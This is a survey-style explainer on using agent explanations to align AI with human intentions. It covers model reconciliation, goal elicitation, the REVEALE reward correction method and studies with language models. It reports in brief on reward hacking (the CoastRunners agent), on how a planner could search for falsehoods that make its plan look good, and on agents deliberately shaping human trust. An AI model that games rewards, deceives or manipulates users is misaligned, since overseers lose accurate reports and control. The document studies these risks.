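# Using explanations to align AI agents with human intentions: one agent, many agents and human-AI teams

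## What does it mean to align an agent through explanations?

Aligning an agent through explanations means using the agent's account of its own behaviour to find and correct its misunderstandings of what people want. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions to pursue a goal. Examples include a household robot, a game-playing program, and a language model that reads email and books meetings. An explanation is information that answers a question about the agent, such as why it took a step, what its goal is, or what it would do if circumstances changed. Alignment is the match between what an agent does and what the people it serves intend or value.

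An agent's policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. Many agents learn their policy by trying to maximise a score, called the reward function, that stands in for what people want. A person can specify this score, or the agent can infer it from examples of behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Either way, the score can fail to match what people want, and the agent may then become very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

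### A cup of tea

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot picks the shortest plan, which is to take the nearest leaves, poor ones left at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. It has followed its instructions, but the user wanted tea made with good leaves and either forgot to mention it or never considered that the robot might use the poor ones.

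Their formal definition is stricter than the story suggests. A stated goal is misaligned with the user's true goal if the robot has at least one plan that achieves the stated goal but not the true one. The request for "tea" was therefore misaligned before the robot moved, because it allowed the bad plan. Whether a goal is misaligned also depends on the robot's circumstances. In a kitchen with only good leaves, the same request might have been aligned.

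Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the user whether tea is all they want is bound to fail, because the gap comes from the user's beliefs about the task as well as from forgetfulness. For example, nobody thinks to specify that tea needs water. If the robot instead announces its plan, including its use of old leaves, the user can object to the mistake without having to imagine it in advance.

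### What should the agent be aligned with?

The tea story turns on the difference between an instruction and an intention. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that an agent might follow, and finds a difficulty with each:

- **Instructions.** The agent does what the person tells it to do. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and got exactly that. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
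- **Expressed intentions.** The agent does what the person means. To do this it may need a good deal of background knowledge about language, culture and institutions. The intention may also rest on bad information, or aim at harm.
- **Revealed preferences.** The agent does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer. But many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, people seldom reveal what they would want in rare situations such as emergencies, and some of their choices harm them.
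- **Informed preferences.** The agent does what the person would want if they were rational and had the facts. Somebody has to decide how to correct the preferences that people actually show, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt others.
- **Interests.** The agent does what is objectively best for the person. Stealing may be in my interest, Gabriel points out, without my being entitled to steal.
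- **Values.** The agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel prefers this option, because principles can combine a person's directions with limits on them. It leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

Gabriel does not discuss what explanations can do for each of these, but the definitions suggest that explanations are most useful for closing the gap between instructions and intentions, since the person who hears the explanation usually knows best what they meant.

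Explanations can also help an agent understand a user's preferences. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe an LLM-based personal assistant that organises a user's week and has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints. Suppose it keeps Friday afternoons free because the user has declined every Friday meeting since September. If it gives that reason, the user can reply that they were taking a course, which has now ended. The assistant could not have learned this from the user's behaviour alone. An explanation may also bring up a fact that changes what the user wants, which moves their preferences somewhat closer to informed ones.

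Explanations do less to align an agent with interests and values. The assistant can disclose that it put a work deadline ahead of a family dinner, and the user can approve. The approval shows that the user accepts the trade-off, but not that it was good for the user or fair to the family.

### The loop, step by step

The agent explains itself, the person compares the explanation with what they meant and responds, and the agent updates. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) illustrates this with a self-driving car. The car has learned from recorded trips in which drivers always stopped for people crossing the road with dogs, and no dog appeared alone. At least four reward functions fit these recordings equally well: one ignores dogs, and the others reward stopping for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any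 object, even a plastic bag. The designers want the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but suppose it has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs.

1. **The agent explains.** A person asks the car to explain its reward in a scene with a dog and its owner. The car reports how much each feature counts: 0.5 for a pedestrian together with dogs, 0.25 for a pedestrian, 0.15 for dogs and 0.1 for other objects.
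2. **The person compares.** The weight on dogs looks too low. A car with these weights might not stop for a dog on its own.
3. **The person responds.** They reject the explanation. The car then presents the explanation that another candidate reward function would give, and the person ranks it above the original.
4. **The agent updates.** The car shifts to a reward function whose explanations fit the person's ranking, and works out its policy from that. The checking then starts again, until the explanations pass.

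The car could have behaved faultlessly in the recorded situations, so a person who judged only its behaviour would have found nothing to correct. The explanation revealed an error about a situation that was not in the recordings, before the car met a stray dog.

In this example, the loop works only if the reported weights are the ones that determine how the car drives, which is the problem of faithfulness. The person must also recognize from the figure 0.15 that an accident is possible. Mahmud and his co-authors consider checks of this kind simple enough for non-experts, but their method assumes a critic (a person or an automated function) who can reason about which features make a situation good or bad, and not every user will be able to do that from a row of decimals.

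Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have given the two-way process its best-known name, transparent value alignment. They argue for it in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). They start from a setting in which a person and an agent work towards the same reward, but only the person knows the reward, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Ideally the person would choose the actions that teach the agent the most, but this requires keeping track of what the agent currently believes, which may be more than a human mind can handle. Sanneman and Shah therefore propose that the agent report its current understanding of the reward, so that the person can see what the agent has missed and teach it that.

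*Transparent Value Alignment* is the title of both a short conference paper (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) and a longer doctoral thesis (Sanneman, 2023). The thesis presents the framework as communication and inference in both directions. The agent infers the person's goals, and explanations help the person follow what the agent has inferred. Sanneman also concluded from an experiment with human subjects that the match between a person's reward function and an agent's has two components. Feature alignment is how far the person and the agent care about the same things to the same degree. Policy alignment is how far they would act alike on a given reward function. For example, a user and a robot could agree that leaf quality matters more than speed and still differ over what to do in the kitchen.

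### Changing the agent, the mental model or only the trust

An explanation can have an effect without improving the agent. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tracks three quantities that help separate the possible effects: the user's true values, the robot's estimate of those values, and the user's estimate of the robot's current values. In the experiment, a human commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map. The values, which only the commander knows at the start, are four percentages, adding up to 100, for saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources.

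Suppose the commander's true weight on time is 60 per cent, the scouts estimate it at 30 per cent, and the commander believes their estimate is right. The scouts then explain a proposal in a way that reveals their estimate. The commander now has a better mental model of the scouts, meaning a picture of how an agent works and what it will do next. The scouts' estimate is still wrong, and it improves only if the commander's response moves it towards 60. A worse outcome is that the explanation could sound sensible and increase the commander's trust in the scouts without changing either their estimate or the commander's belief about it.

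Only one of these effects, the change in the scouts' estimate, alters the agent. Yuan and colleagues complained in 2022 that most systems for explaining AI never changed the agent. They called the usual arrangement "static machine–dynamic human", meaning that people learn about a fixed system, and their replies may alter the next explanation but rarely the system's decisions. Alignment described as "bidirectional" does not necessarily change the agent either. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, uses the word for two processes, aligning AI to humans and aligning humans to AI. The second covers people's efforts to understand, criticise and adapt to AI systems, which can succeed without changing the system.

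A better mental model can still help indirectly by improving the corrections people give. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a person teaching a car to drive on a motorway. Without feedback, the teacher may demonstrate overtaking, lane changes and merging more or less at random. Once the car shows that it is most uncertain about merging, the teacher can concentrate on that.

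The tea robot shows what happens when the user's mental model is wrong. Later in the story, the user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, and take the good leaves from the cupboard, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders. The correction is useless as a plan, but it contains a clue to what the user wants. Mechergui and Sreedharan want the robot to extract that clue by working out what would be true at the end of the plan if the user's beliefs were correct. Good leaves would be in the tea, and a ladder would be standing by the cupboard. The robot still has to find out, with as few questions as possible, which of these facts the user cares about. If the user had known that the robot could not climb ladders, they could have given a more useful correction.

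Trust is harder to interpret because higher trust is an improvement only when the agent deserves it. Habibian and colleagues treat trust as a separate outcome and find that robots that communicate what they have learned generally score higher on trust or a closely related measure, though the researchers do not claim this for every definition of trust. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis, and they aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance.

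In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose agents that estimate a person's trust and expectations and deliberately act to shape them, for instance by slowing down or making their movements clearer when trust is slipping. They acknowledge that any agent able to influence a person for good could use the same means to do harm. In a small pilot study, students steered a robot dog competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who did not know the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This is somewhat reassuring, because the observers were responding to real differences in the driving, but the pilot did not test whether a robot could earn better ratings without driving any better.

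These effects need separate measurements. Researchers often measure the agent's learning by its regret, the difference in reward between the best possible behaviour and the behaviour the agent has learned. They test people's mental models by asking what the agent has learned or what it will do. They measure trust with questionnaires, or by watching whether people follow the agent's suggestions. An explanation can improve one of these results without improving the others. Yuan and colleagues found that some explanations that helped people interact with the scouts did not necessarily improve people's sense of how well the scouts had understood them.

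### One agent, several agents, several people

Nearly everything so far, like much of the research, concerns one person and one agent. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers from a search that ended in November 2023 and found that most considered alignment between only two parties. They define value alignment more broadly, as an ongoing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups.

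In other settings, one person may direct several agents, as the commander does with the scouts. Several people may also depend on one agent, as when the calendar assistant has to fit a user's week around family and colleagues with their own priorities. And agents may explain themselves to other agents, for example if each of those people has an assistant and the assistants negotiate a time before any person sees it. A human-agent team, in which people and agents rely on one another to finish a shared task, can involve any of these arrangements.

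Even when several agents each explain themselves accurately, they can together produce a result that none of the explanations accounts for. Several people can compare the same explanation with different intentions. When one agent explains itself to another, neither may know what people wanted.

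## How does an agent work out what a person needs to be told?

An agent usually knows far more about its situation than a person wants to hear. A robot that explained its route by reciting its whole map would be accurate but not very helpful. The agent has to work out which facts this particular person is missing. The best-developed method, model reconciliation, comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In model reconciliation, the agent explains a plan by correcting the beliefs that make the plan look wrong to the person.

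*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. Earlier planning systems explained a plan in terms of their own model of the task, which the paper compares to a soliloquy. Such an explanation may satisfy an engineer who knows the system well, but other people judge the plan using a different model, in which the agent's best plan can look wasteful or impossible.

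### The smallest set of corrections

A planning model consists of the initial facts, the goal, and the available actions, each with its cost, effects and required conditions. R is the agent's model, and H is the person's picture of that model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan would fail in M. The agent picks a plan π with the lowest cost in R. The person needs an explanation if another plan has a lower cost than π in H.

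An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, each of which has to agree with R. It is complete when

C(π, H + E) ≤ C(p, H + E) for every plan p.

In other words, once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better to them. The agent looks for the smallest E that meets this condition.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to take a photo inside a damaged building. A commander outside follows the robot on a map made before the disaster. The costs in this table are illustrative.

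| Route | Cost on the commander's map | Cost on the robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 5 | impossible (blocked) |
| Through two collapsed walls | impossible (walls standing) | 6 |
| Side corridor, after clearing rubble | 10 | 10 |

The robot chooses the route through the collapsed walls, which has a cost of 6. If it tells the commander only that the main corridor is blocked, the commander will expect it to clear the rubble. If it reports only that the two walls have fallen, the commander will see that the new route is possible but still think the main corridor has a lower cost, so the commander needs all three corrections. If the robot also knows that a door at the far end of the building has jammed, it can leave that out, because the door doesn't affect which route is best.

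To find the smallest explanation, the planner starts from H and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. It makes a new plan in each corrected model and stops when its own plan is optimal there. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems after planting errors in the simulated person's model. In two of the three kinds of problem, one to three corrections were enough when the model had ten errors. In the third, the planner had to correct at least four of the five errors. The search also slows down quickly as the number of errors grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three errors and nearly two hours with ten.

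The smallest explanation that justifies a plan may stop working when the person learns more. Fetch, a real robot, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down, but a person might not expect it to tuck its arm. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm makes the four-step plan optimal as far as they know. But if they later learn that the robot must also crouch, and don't know that tucking the arm makes it crouch, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation would tell them that driving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. The plan then remains optimal however many other differences between their understanding and the robot's they learn about.

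Several explanations may also tie for smallest. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users can value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

Studies with people give the basic idea some support. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2022) describes one in which participants played the commander and judged a robot's routes. Using the explanations, most could tell whether a route was possible and whether it was the best. In another, participants explained a route to a teammate with a different map. When the researchers asked them to reveal as little as possible, most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones. People seem to do something like model reconciliation without being taught it, at least when the subject is a map.

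The method assumes that the agent knows what the person believes, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the agent can. The second assumption causes few problems on a map with a few corridors. But if the plan is long and complicated, a person could have all the right facts and still not see why it is good.

Another approach relies more on the person's questions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn a question such as "why not take the side corridor?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner can then produce a plan that obeys the constraint, and the person can compare it with the original. The agent needs to guess less about the person's beliefs, but the person has to know which alternative to ask about.

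### Doing what the person expects

An agent can choose a less surprising plan instead of explaining a surprising one. Researchers call this explicable planning. The agent looks for a plan that works in its own model and is close to the best plan in the person's model, even if a more efficient plan exists.

The rescue robot cannot do exactly what the commander expects, because the main corridor is blocked. Its closest option is to clear the rubble in the side corridor, at a cost of 10. It then needs to tell the commander only that the main corridor is blocked.

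Chakraborti and colleagues let the planner weigh the two options. It minimises the number of corrections plus α times the plan's extra cost, where α sets the weight given to that cost. The route through the walls needs three corrections and has no extra cost, so it scores 3. The side corridor needs one correction and has an extra cost of 4, so it scores 1 + 4α. If α is below 0.5, the robot takes the side corridor and clears the rubble. If α is above 0.5, it goes through the walls and explains itself. A low α suits a robot with a poor radio link because it favours plans that need fewer messages.

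In one study, 27 people judged routes in a simulated rescue. On average, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and the plans that people expected cost 16 and needed none. The compromise plans shortened the explanations, but participants asked for explanations about as often as they did with the robot's best plans, since both looked suboptimal on their maps.

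Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a plan was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of checking a route. The samples are small, with 25 cases of compromise plans and 40 of expected ones.

Fitting in with expectations has another drawback that the formula leaves out. If the robot clears the rubble, the commander never learns about the gap in the walls, which the commander may need later to send in a rescue team.

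### When the agent has the wrong goal

Model reconciliation is designed for situations like the rescue example, where the robot is right about the building and the commander's map is out of date. Every correction has to agree with the agent's model, so the person's beliefs move towards the agent's.

The main objection to relying on this kind of explanation for alignment is that it can be complete without bringing the agent's goal in line with what the user wants. Consider the household robot that made tea with poor leaves. The user thought its goal was tea made with good leaves, but its goal was just tea. Since the goal is part of the planning model, the robot can correct the user's belief by saying, "My goal doesn't include good leaves." The user now understands why the tea is bad, and the explanation is complete because the plan is optimal in the user's corrected picture of the robot.

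That explanation is true, and it could prompt the user to object. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person may then negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their method does not work out what the change should be. They also point out that if the corrections no longer had to agree with the agent's model, the agent could use the same search to find falsehoods that would make its plan look good.

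In Mechergui and Sreedharan's account of goal alignment, people state the wrong goal partly because they have false beliefs about the task or the agent. The agent still compares its model with the person's, but it uses the person's mistakes to infer what they want. Much other work on alignment tries to learn a reward function from demonstrations. Mechergui and Sreedharan choose a simpler setting, in which a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and argue that false beliefs are still a problem there.

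In the tea example, the user's true goal must include what the user asked for. It can also include other facts, but only those that would be true at the end of the user's plan if the robot could climb the ladder. If a robot can make all of these facts true in its own way, it does so without asking the user anything. This robot can't, because one of the facts is that it used the ladder.

The robot therefore estimates how likely each fact is to be part of the goal by checking whether it would make the user's plan sensible. Fetching a ladder is wasted effort if any tea will do, but reasonable if the leaves have to be good. To check a fact, the robot adds it to the stated goal and finds the plan that would achieve both with the least effort, according to the user's model. The closer that effort is to the effort of the user's own plan, the more likely the fact is to be part of the goal. By this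 test, the user might also want the ladder to be used.

The robot then asks first about the facts that would most help it determine whether it can achieve the goal. Once it learns that the user doesn't care about the ladder, it can make the tea with good leaves and achieve everything else on the list, even if it hasn't asked about the leaves. Over ten runs of the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions and never more than eight.

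The method needed no questions on 13 of 25 benchmark problems. It did worst on block-stacking problems, where it asked about nearly every candidate fact. The user was simulated and always answered correctly. The method assumes that the agent knows the user's beliefs and that the user's stated goal is part of the true one, so it can add something the user left out but cannot discover that the user asked for something they would regret, as King Midas did.

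### Can language models find a hidden goal by asking?

A language model might ask such questions without a specially built planner. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from their current account, and they incur overdraft fees.

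To test whether asking helps, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems across five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks, driving deliveries and operating planetary rovers. They removed some of the person's goals from the agent's version of each problem and gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation. They then showed the language model both versions, without the hidden goals, and the plan the person expected, and asked it to list all the person's goals.

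In the first experiment, the models answered directly, and none asked a question unprompted. In the second, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and another language model, a version of DeepSeek, played the human who answered. The table shows the percentage of problems in which a model listed every goal and nothing else, with the first of two wordings of the instructions.

| Task | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
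|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack (serving snacks) | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

With the first wording, asking questions helped Gemma a great deal on Blocksworld but made little difference on the other tasks, and Qwen got worse at four of the five. With the second wording, Gemma improved on all five tasks and Qwen on three, though both usually started from lower scores. Scores fell partly because the answers to the models' questions led them to add goals the person didn't have. With the first wording, Qwen did this in 5 per cent of its Rovers responses when it asked no questions and 34 per cent when it did.

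Even the improvements are hard to interpret because the human was simulated. DeepSeek, which played the human, had a complete list of the true goals and often just recited them, so the questioner had little to work out. At other times DeepSeek gave false information, such as saying there were no goals beyond those already listed. On the goal alignment account, real people cannot produce a complete list of their goals, so the experiment does not show how well a model could question an actual customer. It also tested only fairly small open models, and the strongest commercial ones might do better.

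### When a person's own goals conflict

Sometimes a person wants several things that cannot all happen, even though they have no false beliefs about the agent and have forgotten nothing. The agent then needs to tell them which of their goals conflict and what they would have to give up.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening. A planner can identify these two goals as a minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that cannot all be achieved, but where dropping any one makes the rest achievable. It can also compute the smallest sets of goals to drop so that the rest become possible. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is that they would have to cancel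 the match.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of delivering these explanations. They gave 131 people recruited online a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the highest-scoring combination they could. The planner and the language models had no access to the points, so they could only identify which combinations were possible, not which scored highest.

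One group chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers built from templates. The other group could type their own questions or pick from suggestions. Language models translated these questions for the planner, the planner computed the conflicts, and the language models then put the results into ordinary English.

The dialogue group scored 20.8 out of 27 on average and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The dialogue group asked half as many questions, 11.4 against 22.8, but this overstates the saving because a single question could trigger several queries to the planner. Its questions produced about 42 queries per person. Participants still rated the dialogue as significantly more helpful.

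In the dialogue group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the dialogue benefits people who engage with it, although more motivated participants might have both asked more questions and planned better.

Both groups had explanations, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped. Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explanations of goal conflicts were better than none. They checked 100 randomly chosen questions from the dialogue group and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether its summaries of the planner's answers were accurate, so the higher helpfulness ratings are not evidence that participants received better information.

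## How can an agent's account of its goals help a person correct them?

The tea robot's goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. Many agents instead learn a reward function, which weighs several considerations against one another, by watching what people do. Such an agent can consider everything a person cares about and still give one thing far too little weight. If it reports the reward function it has learned, a person may be able to find the error and correct it.

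### Learning a reward from behaviour

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The robot scores its movements on four features: how upright the cup is, how close it stays to the table, and how far it is from a laptop and from any person. In a linear reward function, each feature has a fixed weight, and the reward in situation s is

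R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i and θᵢ is its weight. The reward for a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of situations, is the sum of the rewards along the way. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights. The four percentages that the robot scouts learned from their commander are weights of this kind.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights that would make sense of the person's demonstrations. People don't demonstrate perfectly, so researchers often assume that they are "noisily rational", which means that they usually choose better trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones:

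P(τ | θ, β) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′))

The sum covers every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably they choose good ones. Suppose there are only two trajectories, with rewards of 3 and 2. If β is 0, the person picks at random. If β is 1, they pick the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99 per cent of the time. The robot searches for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

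Usually many sets of weights fit equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every weight and halving β changes nethe probabilities nor which trajectory is best. Other ambiguities can cause accidents. If two features always occur together, as pedestrians and dogs did in the self-driving car's recordings, the data can determine the total of their weights but not how to divide it. If a feature never varies, its weight adds the same amount to every trajectory and cancels out of the formula.

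A person's inattention has a similar effect. Someone who is concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, although they do want the robot to stay away from it. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own βᵢ:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

If βᵢ is close to 0, the person isn't attending to feature i, and any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations. Since βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product, a person who doesn't care about the laptop looks the same to the robot as one who cares but forgot about it. The robot needs other information to tell them apart.

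### Ruling out rewards by their explanations

One source of that information is a person's reaction to the reward itself. The self-driving car example comes from a method called REVEALE, which Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), set out in full. The agent starts with pairs of trajectories, ranked so that it knows which of each pair is better. It applies the noisily rational formula to each pair, so the probability that τ₁ ranks above τ₂ is

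exp(βR(τ₁)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂)))

From these probabilities it finds the most likely reward function, which it then explains to a tester in situations from the recordings.

A tester who rejects an explanation can state how much each feature should have contributed. If that is too difficult, they can rank the explanation against an alternative, as in the car example. For linear rewards, the agent then rules out every reward function whose explanation is more like the rejected one than the preferred one, and picks the most likely of those that remain.

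The table below uses invented weights to show how the set of candidates shrinks. Each weight is a reward for stopping when that feature is present. "Any object" covers people and dogs as well as plastic bags. The car stops if the total is above 0.4.

| Candidate: stop for | Pedestrian | Dog | Both together | Any object | Total, pedestrian with dogs | Total, dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
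| A. Pedestrians | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B. Pedestrians with dogs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| C. Pedestrians or dogs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D. Any object | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The recordings only include pedestrians with dogs, and all four candidates have the same total for that case. As before, the designers want C but the car has picked B, and the tester prefers C's weights to B's.

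That rules out B. It also rules out D, whose weights are more like B's than C's. Cosine similarity is 1 for weights in the same proportions and 0 for weights with nothing in common. D scores 0.37 with B and 0.15 with C. A scores 0.27 with B and 0.78 with C, so A remains a candidate. If the car now picks A, the tester sees that A gives dogs no weight and ranks C above it, which leaves only C.

D was ruled out because its weights resembled the rejected ones, so nobody had to object to stopping for plastic bags. This result depends on the agent and the tester judging similarity the same way, which Mahmud and colleagues assume.

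If the reward is linear and the explanation reports its weights, one correct explanation written by the tester provably removes all the ambiguity. This has limited use, because a person who could write out the correct weights could have given them to the agent directly. Ranking explanations is easier. In theory, each ranking of two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so removing x per cent of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) rankings. Four rankings would remove 90 per cent and seven would remove 99 per cent. Real explanations may not be random in the required sense, and in the experiments the agents needed 64 rankings to reach their best accuracy with linear rewards and 256 with rewards represented by neural networks.

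Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five small simulated tasks with misleading training data. The table shows the average reward (higher is better) that agents earned in new situations. The baseline used the ranked trajectories without explanations.

| Task | Problem with the training data | Baseline | REVEALE, signed weights | REVEALE, saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
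| WaterWorld | Water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs never appear alone | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | There is no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | Roads with good phone reception have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always have the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

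With signed weights, REVEALE came close to the best possible reward on four of the five tasks and improved on the baseline in all five. More trajectories would not have produced the same improvement. The baseline methods stopped getting more accurate after 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks, because further trajectories from the same source added no information about the new situations.

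Saliency maps, a common way to explain neural networks, show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not in which direction. A tester can see that dogs matter a lot but not whether they make stopping better or worse. On DogWalk, agents corrected with saliency maps did much worse than agents that had no explanations.

The main weakness of these results is that they involved no human participants. The analysis assumes that every ranking is correct, and for linear rewards a ranking gives the candidates it excludes a probability of zero. One mistake could therefore rule out the right reward permanently. Mahmud and colleagues later listed explanations in ordinary language and guarantees that allow for an inaccurate critic as future work.

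### Asking for the missing demonstration

The coffee robot of Merker and colleagues already uses ordinary language. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration, rather than asking them to judge a set of weights.

To find that feature, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A person who is careful about the laptop will keep the cup at a similar distance from it each time. Features differ in how much variation counts as a lot, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who pay attention to a feature and others who ignore it, and measure the variation in both cases. The robot then works out which set of features the person most probably neglected.

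High variation could also mean that the feature doesn't matter. To avoid pointless questions, a language model first removes features that it predicts a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot will then never ask about the fork, even if this person has a reason to care about it.

The robot names the neglected feature in a standard sentence and asks the person to focus on it in a few more demonstrations. It then learns from all the demonstrations together, assuming that the person attended to everything except the laptop at first, and mainly to the laptop afterwards. It represents this assumption by setting each βᵢ high or low for each set of demonstrations. The laptop's weight then comes mostly from the new demonstrations and the other weights mostly from the old ones.

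In simulations, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and could ask for up to five more demonstrations. It generally learned a better reward by asking about the features it had identified than by asking about random ones.

Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first carried out the movement it rated best, so that the person could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance to people and distance to the laptop.

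The learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when participants had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. These differences were statistically significant but small, since 0.021 is only about 2 per cent of the full range of rewards in the test set.

The study made the task easier than it would be in a kitchen. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find that feature itself. The researchers also told participants about all four objectives in advance and reminded them before each condition. No participant was free to be indifferent to the laptop, so the study could not show whether the robot can distinguish indifference from neglect.

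The conditions also differed in how the robot learned, because it used the special weighting only after an explanation, when it had reason to believe the person was focusing on the named feature. To see how much this mattered, Merker and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weighting. The demonstrations that followed an explanation then made the reward worse by 0.017, much like the other demonstrations. When they instead applied the weighting to all three conditions, the results still tended to favour explanations, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

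They argue that a robot is not justified in assuming what a person was focusing on unless it asked them to focus on it. This is reasonable, but it means the benefit came largely from interpreting the demonstrations differently. There is little evidence that the demonstrations themselves were more useful, though with only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

Participants changed their behaviour after an explanation. Most said they had emphasised the feature that the robot named, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem. They also became less careful about the other features. When the robot asked about distance to people, distances to the laptop varied more than three times as much as without guidance.

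But the average distance to the named object hardly changed. One reason is that the request was ambiguous, because participants knew which feature the robot was unsure about but not what it currently believed. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, while others moved the cup as far away as they could.

Explanations did not make teaching feel like significantly less work. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing movement.

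### What people understand about a reward

A fuller account of the reward could show people what the agent currently believes, but only if they can understand it. Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations that describe a reward's features from explanations that show the behaviour it leads to. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they tested a broad range of explanations on human participants and compared them.

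Giving people direct information about the reward worked well whether the reward had few features or many. But rewards with more features were harder to understand, and people who received all or nearly all of the information reported a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. For example, the coffee robot could combine its distances to people and to the laptop into one feature called "keeping clear of things". When rewards were complex, people reported a lower workload with abstractions and rated them more highly.

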